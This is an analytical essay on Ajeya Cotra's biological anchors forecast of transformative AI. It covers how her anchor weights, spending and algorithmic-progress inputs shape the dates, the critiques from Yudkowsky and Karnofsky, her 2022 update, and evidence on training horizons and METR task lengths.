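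*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the report but doubts that its arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Filan similarly asked Cotra whether the comparison with biology gave her estimates false precision. She said her own distribution was somewhat wider than the calculated one, but her uncertainty was more like 10 to 80 years than spread evenly from one year to 1,000, and she thought the anchors had helped to narrow it.

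### Changing the weights

Cotra first gave all six anchors equal weight, then split the weight equally among the three horizon anchors alone. Both medians were close to her final one.

Using the bell curves, the probability that 3e34 FLOP is enough is 46% with Cotra's weights, 47% with 15% on each of the six anchors, and 45% with 30% on each of the horizon anchors. These results are similar because, in all three cases, the weight on anchors that require less compute than the medium horizon anchor roughly balances the weight on those that require more. The median would hardly have moved if she had given the medium horizon 10% or 50%, provided she had split the difference evenly between the two sides.

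Cotra told Filan that equal weights on all six anchors gave similar results. When he asked whether that was true of the near future, which she had said mattered most, she conceded that the probabilities for 5 and 10 years were quite different. The lifetime anchor is the main cause. On the straight-line trends, the largest run in 2030 uses about 6e27 FLOP, a little under that anchor's median of 1e28. Raising its weight from 5% to 15% therefore adds almost 5 points to a 2030 probability that was only 8%. So the check supports the date of 2050, but it gives much less support to the chance of TAI within 10 years, which was the part of the forecast that could have changed Open Philanthropy's plans.

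Putting all the weight on one anchor moves the median a long way. If all three horizon anchors had the medium anchor's algorithmic progress, the straight-line trends would reach the short horizon median in 2036, the medium one in 2045 and the long one in 2070. The gap between medium and long is so much larger because spending and algorithmic progress have both reached their limits by then, so most further progress has to come from cheaper hardware. Cotra's actual settings bring these dates closer together because she allowed more algorithmic progress for the anchors that require more compute.

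The other inputs matter too. Cotra changed several of them in the spreadsheet while Filan was interviewing her:

| Change | Effect on the probability |
|---|---|
| Spending starts at $100 billion instead of $1 billion | within five years: from 3% to 10% |
| Spending doubles every year instead of every 2.5 years | by 2036: from 20% to 25% |
| No algorithmic progress | by 2036: from 20% to 12%; by 2100: from about 80% to 60% |

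Higher ceilings on hardware and algorithmic progress would mostly change the forecast for years after 2060. Cotra's decision to lower the probability that training would need little compute had a larger effect on the median. She estimated that without this adjustment, and without her expectation that AI would improve gradually, her dates would have been at least five years earlier and perhaps ten.

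### The aggressive and conservative cases

Cotra also published two sets of inputs that she thought someone could reasonably defend, one aggressive and one conservative. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique of a survey of AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy's co-CEO, collects the results:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
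| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |
| TAI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Shah's summary gives 2080 for the conservative median, but the critique quotes Cotra's figure of about 2090. A commenter on the critique pointed out that the two cases aren't the ends of a confidence interval. Cotra didn't attach a probability to the range between them, so averaging them wouldn't give a better estimate than her best guess.

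The aggressive case puts 50% on the lifetime and short horizon anchors together, twice as much as her best guess. If the weights are added in order of increasing compute, the 50% point then falls at the top of the short horizon anchor instead of halfway through the medium one. The weights probably can't account for the whole difference between the two forecasts. To reach 45% by 2036 from these two anchors alone, nearly all of their probability would have to lie at compute levels that are affordable by then. On the straight-line trends, however, a developer could afford only about 2e29 FLOP in 2036, a fiftieth of the short horizon median. Algorithmic progress and the other anchors make up part of the shortfall, but some of the other inputs must be more favourable as well.

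The conservative case assumes that the largest training run in 2025 will cost $300 million, while Cotra's best guess assumes $1 billion. This alone would delay the forecast by only a year or two, because the trends, at their full rate, make up a threefold difference in little more than a year. Most of the 40-year gap between the conservative median and her best guess must come from the other inputs.

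## Rival weightings and the evidence since 2020

Cotra's aggressive case put half the probability on the two anchors that need the least compute, and by August 2022 her own view had moved in that direction. In her two-year update, she gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. By her calculation, her odds of TAI by 2036 had roughly tripled since 2020. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, still cited 2040 as her median but guessed that her dates had become earlier since.

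### More weight on the short horizon

The biggest reason for Cotra's change was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting models could soon do the rest. If the field would otherwise need ten years to build an AI scientist, automation that made it ten times faster would cut that to about one year.

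The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Models can train on a huge amount of code, and code shows much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and experimenting. A model could also improve AI by trying many small changes to network designs and training methods and keeping the ones that work. She had argued for longer horizons in 2020 on the premise that a model would have to learn new skills as quickly as a person, but this work wouldn't require that.

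Cotra still thought that training a model to learn efficiently would take a lot of compute. Some people pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from a couple of hours of playing each one. She replied that it spent those hours learning how the game behaves and then used search to choose its moves. A person watching the game would work out what was going on in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds.

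She also gave "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, a separate anchor. A language model's horizon is about one subjective second, while the midpoint of the short band is 32 seconds, so GPT-N needs about 3e29 FLOP instead of 1e31. The model could still get further training on longer tasks, as long as that took far less data. On the straight-line trends from her 2020 inputs, the largest training run reaches 3e29 FLOP in about 2032. Cotra had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, and correcting this moves the date to about 2030.

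In 2022, however, DeepMind showed that language models of a given size should be trained on more data than earlier scaling laws had suggested. Cotra's method takes the model's size from the brain, so more data means more compute and a later date for TAI. A reader found it strange that a way to train good models with less compute should make TAI look further off. Whether the date should move depends on whether TAI requires a model of a certain size or only a certain level of performance.

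Another reader questioned the lower bar, arguing that computing power limits AI research at least as much as labour does. If so, automating the researchers would speed up the field much less than in Cotra's example.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had criticised her discount for cheap training, shortened his timelines earlier than Cotra did, and by more. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was roughly 2050 in early 2020. That November he gave a 50% chance that a "point of no return", after which it would be too late to change AI's course, would come by 2030. That point could come before TAI, so the date isn't directly comparable with Cotra's. By August 2021, however, he gave 2029 as the median for his AI timelines.

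Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework and called her report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines. But he thought her distribution over training compute should be much lower, and he worried that the compute requirement would fall faster than she projected. Changing the horizon weights alone wouldn't have given him 2030, because even putting all the weight on the short horizon anchor gives a chance of less than 20% by that year, under the bell curves and straight-line trends used earlier.

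Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, saw this flexibility as a defect. In the comments on his 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked why people who could get either 2030 or 2050 from the same method didn't admit that the intuition came first.

### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Yudkowsky had already rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people find the comparison based on computation more convincing only because they know less about it. Combining several such estimates with wide error bars wouldn't help, because they would all rest on the same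 mistake.

In February 2026, a writer replying to Alexander on LessWrong extended the point about averaging, arguing that rough estimates work well when each is off by a factor of about two. The product of five such guesses typically misses by less than a factor of five, but if one guess has no connection to the answer, the product is worthless. The writer's main example was the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computation comes from nematodes. The writer also compared Cotra's weights to an economic forecast with a 10% chance of the apocalypse and a 10% chance of aliens bringing unlimited wealth, where the extremes might cancel out but that would not make the middle trustworthy.

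Cotra's check with only the three horizon anchors showed that dropping the evolution anchor would barely change her median. The more serious problem is the estimate those three share, that the network would run on ten times the brain's computation. Cotra based part of it on comparisons between human technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they couldn't show how good machine learning was in 2020. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post defended the comparisons because they seemed to work roughly in the few cases where people know the answer, but agreed that the published support was thin.

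Moving weight between the horizon anchors can't correct an error in the assumed size of the network. By Cotra's formula, a network a thousand times smaller would need about 250,000 times less training compute, a much bigger difference than the one between neighbouring horizon anchors.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy accepted many of these criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that people almost certainly wouldn't build TAI by the brute-force training Cotra describes. He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy and improve until some combination of them could automate science. He still found the calculation useful as a rough upper limit on timelines, because once a project can afford brute-force training, it can use that or any cheaper method researchers have found by then.

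On Cotra's projections, developers would be "swimming in compute" by 2060 and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky put the chance of TAI at no less than 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He could also sympathise with estimates from 10% to 50% for 2036.

Yudkowsky answered that a method only provides an upper limit if it would work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model trained at brain scale would level off at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. That prediction failed. As Alexander points out, the scaling laws mostly held, and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026. The largest departure he found was the move in 2024 to letting models compute for longer before answering, which he considered too small to vindicate Yudkowsky. According to the LessWrong reply, this was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted.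 Yudkowsky was right, though, that 2050 was too late. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime.

Karnofsky's defence still holds, but it makes the forecast less informative. An upper limit gives no reason to doubt an earlier date, and he agreed that the report offered no argument against people who expected TAI soon for other reasons. On his reading, the most important number is Cotra's 80% probability that the long horizon anchor's compute, or less, would be enough, and how she divided that 80% among the lower-compute anchors matters much less.

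### Faster algorithms

Alexander also defends the anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest ones cancel out. He says that keeping only the middle one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

Like the equal-weights check, this holds for the median but not for the near future. With the same bell curves, putting all the weight on the medium horizon anchor cuts the probability for 2030 from about 8% to between 2% and 3%.

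Alexander adds that the differences between horizons are small compared with the roughly 12 orders of magnitude between the AI of 2020 and TAI. But GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train, so the short horizon median is 8 orders of magnitude above it and the long horizon median is 15. How much those 7 extra orders of magnitude matter depends on how fast AI developers can cover them.

They moved much faster than Cotra expected, mainly because of better algorithms. Her halving times of two to three years amount to an improvement of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. Alexander reports Epoch AI's estimate, based on data from 2020 to 2025, as 3 times a year. Adding cheaper hardware, higher spending and longer training runs, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold he attributes to Cotra and to a later model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. (Cotra's own settings from 2025 onward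 imply only about 2.5-fold.)

Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold between tasks. According to Alexander, Cotra based her estimate on ImageNet, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while the most advanced AI had much more room to improve.

Yudkowsky had raised a related doubt in 2021. He reckoned that Cotra's rate implied researchers with 2006 techniques could have matched the Go program AlphaGo using only 8 to 16 times as much computation, though in 2006 they could barely train networks more than a few layers deep.

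Correcting the rate isn't enough to change the date, because Cotra also put a ceiling on algorithmic progress. At 3 times a year from 2025, the medium horizon anchor reaches its 1,000-fold ceiling in 2031. After that only hardware and spending improve, and on the straight-line trends the largest run still doesn't reach the anchor's median until 2045. That is the same year as with her slower rate. The picture changes if the ceiling goes too:

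| Anchor | Cotra's rate and ceiling for the medium anchor | Algorithms improve 3 times a year, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2045 | 2036 |
| Long horizon | 2070 | 2041 |

Both columns use Cotra's trends for hardware and spending. When algorithms improve faster, the gap between the short and long horizon dates shrinks from 34 years to 10, so the horizon weights matter less. But the long horizon date requires algorithms to become tens of millions of times more efficient, and five years of data can't show that this is possible.

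Davidson's model, published in 2023, builds on Cotra's and lets AI speed up its own development. That moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into it in 2025, the model gave 2030. He also changed another input, so faster growth doesn't account for the whole shift.

The commenter who had defended the comparisons with nature thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out the speed-up from AI that comes before transformative AI. Alexander disagreed because self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect when he wrote. Self-improvement can't explain much of the error up to 2025, but it may matter more from now on. Later in 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI was already about doubling the speed of programming at the leading companies.

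### Testing the effect of a longer horizon

None of this shows which horizon training needs. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton, Tang and Schulman of OpenAI ran a simple test of Cotra's assumption that doubling the horizon doubles the data needed for training.

They trained networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The reward came immediately, so they created a long horizon artificially by changing how the training algorithm assigned credit. With a horizon of 1, each reward counted only towards the guess that had earned it. With a longer horizon, it also counted towards unrelated earlier guesses. This added noise, and the network needed more examples to average it out. They tried horizons from 1 to 256 steps on networks of many sizes, and measured how many examples each network needed to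 reach 99% accuracy.

The number of examples closely followed a straight line:

examples needed = a + b × horizon

The fixed part, a, is the number of examples the task would need with immediate feedback, and b is the number added by each further step of the horizon. Both depend on the network and on the accuracy required. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks, and at very short horizons the number of examples sometimes fell as the horizon grew. The researchers suspected that their training settings were the cause.

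Suppose that a is 100 times b. Raising the horizon from 1 step to 10 increases the data by only 9%, while raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 increases it about ninefold. Cotra's proportional rule works once the horizon is long enough for the part that grows with the horizon to dominate. At shorter horizons, it overstates how much more data a longer horizon requires. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum post about the experiments, draws the same conclusion but warns that the toy task leaves out sparse rewards, which could increase the data needed.

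The digit task was also easier than real tasks in other ways. Each digit was independent of the last, so the network never had to explore or carry out a plan. The task's 256 steps were also tiny compared with Cotra's upper limit of a billion seconds. Hilton and colleagues didn't know whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

Their other results do suggest that the type of task can matter as much as Cotra thought. To use compute most efficiently, a network learning a one-on-one version of Dota 2 had to train for about 2,000 times as long as one of the same size learning the digits with a horizon of 1, which is roughly the difference between two neighbouring horizon anchors. The researchers considered a longer horizon a plausible cause, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

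### How long a task a model can finish

METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete look like a more direct test. In February 2026, Alexander described the best models as working through tasks of several hours and approaching a full day. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update* calculated that, on the trend up to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the length of tasks models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 125 days. At that pace, it would reach a month in February 2029.

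The length of task that models can complete also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, predicted that by the end of that year models would complete, with 50% reliability, some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. These tasks need few new ideas, and their results are cheap and easy to check.

Alexander uses METR's figures to judge the anchors. He rules out the "seconds" anchor because models can already do tasks that take seconds, yet they aren't transformative. He also cites a guess by the AI Futures Project that serious self-improvement will require the ability to do tasks that take several weeks to several months. He suggests that all three horizons may therefore be wrong by at least a factor of ten.

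METR's task lengths differ from training horizons, so a model's success at day-long tasks would neither confirm nor rule out the short horizon anchor. The model may have learned mostly from immediate feedback, or its training may have included many long tasks.

A real test would require data on how developers divide their training compute. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes splitting training into phases and estimating each phase's compute separately. For a language model, next-word prediction has a horizon of 1, while later training on human feedback arguably has a longer one.

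A few long tasks would hardly change the total. If one data point in a million lasts a day and the rest last a second, the average horizon is about 1.1 seconds, as short as a pure language model's. If one in a thousand lasts a day, the average is still under a minute and a half. If one in ten does, it is 2.4 hours, well into the medium band. METR's results are compatible with all three mixes.

Some evidence also suggests that more compute won't always make it possible to train over longer horizons. Q-learning methods learn to estimate the long-term value of each action. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* argues that current versions don't scale well to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, even with more data, compute and time. Other training methods may not have this limit. If they do, the long horizon anchor underestimates the compute needed, and training over long horizons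 will require a better algorithm.
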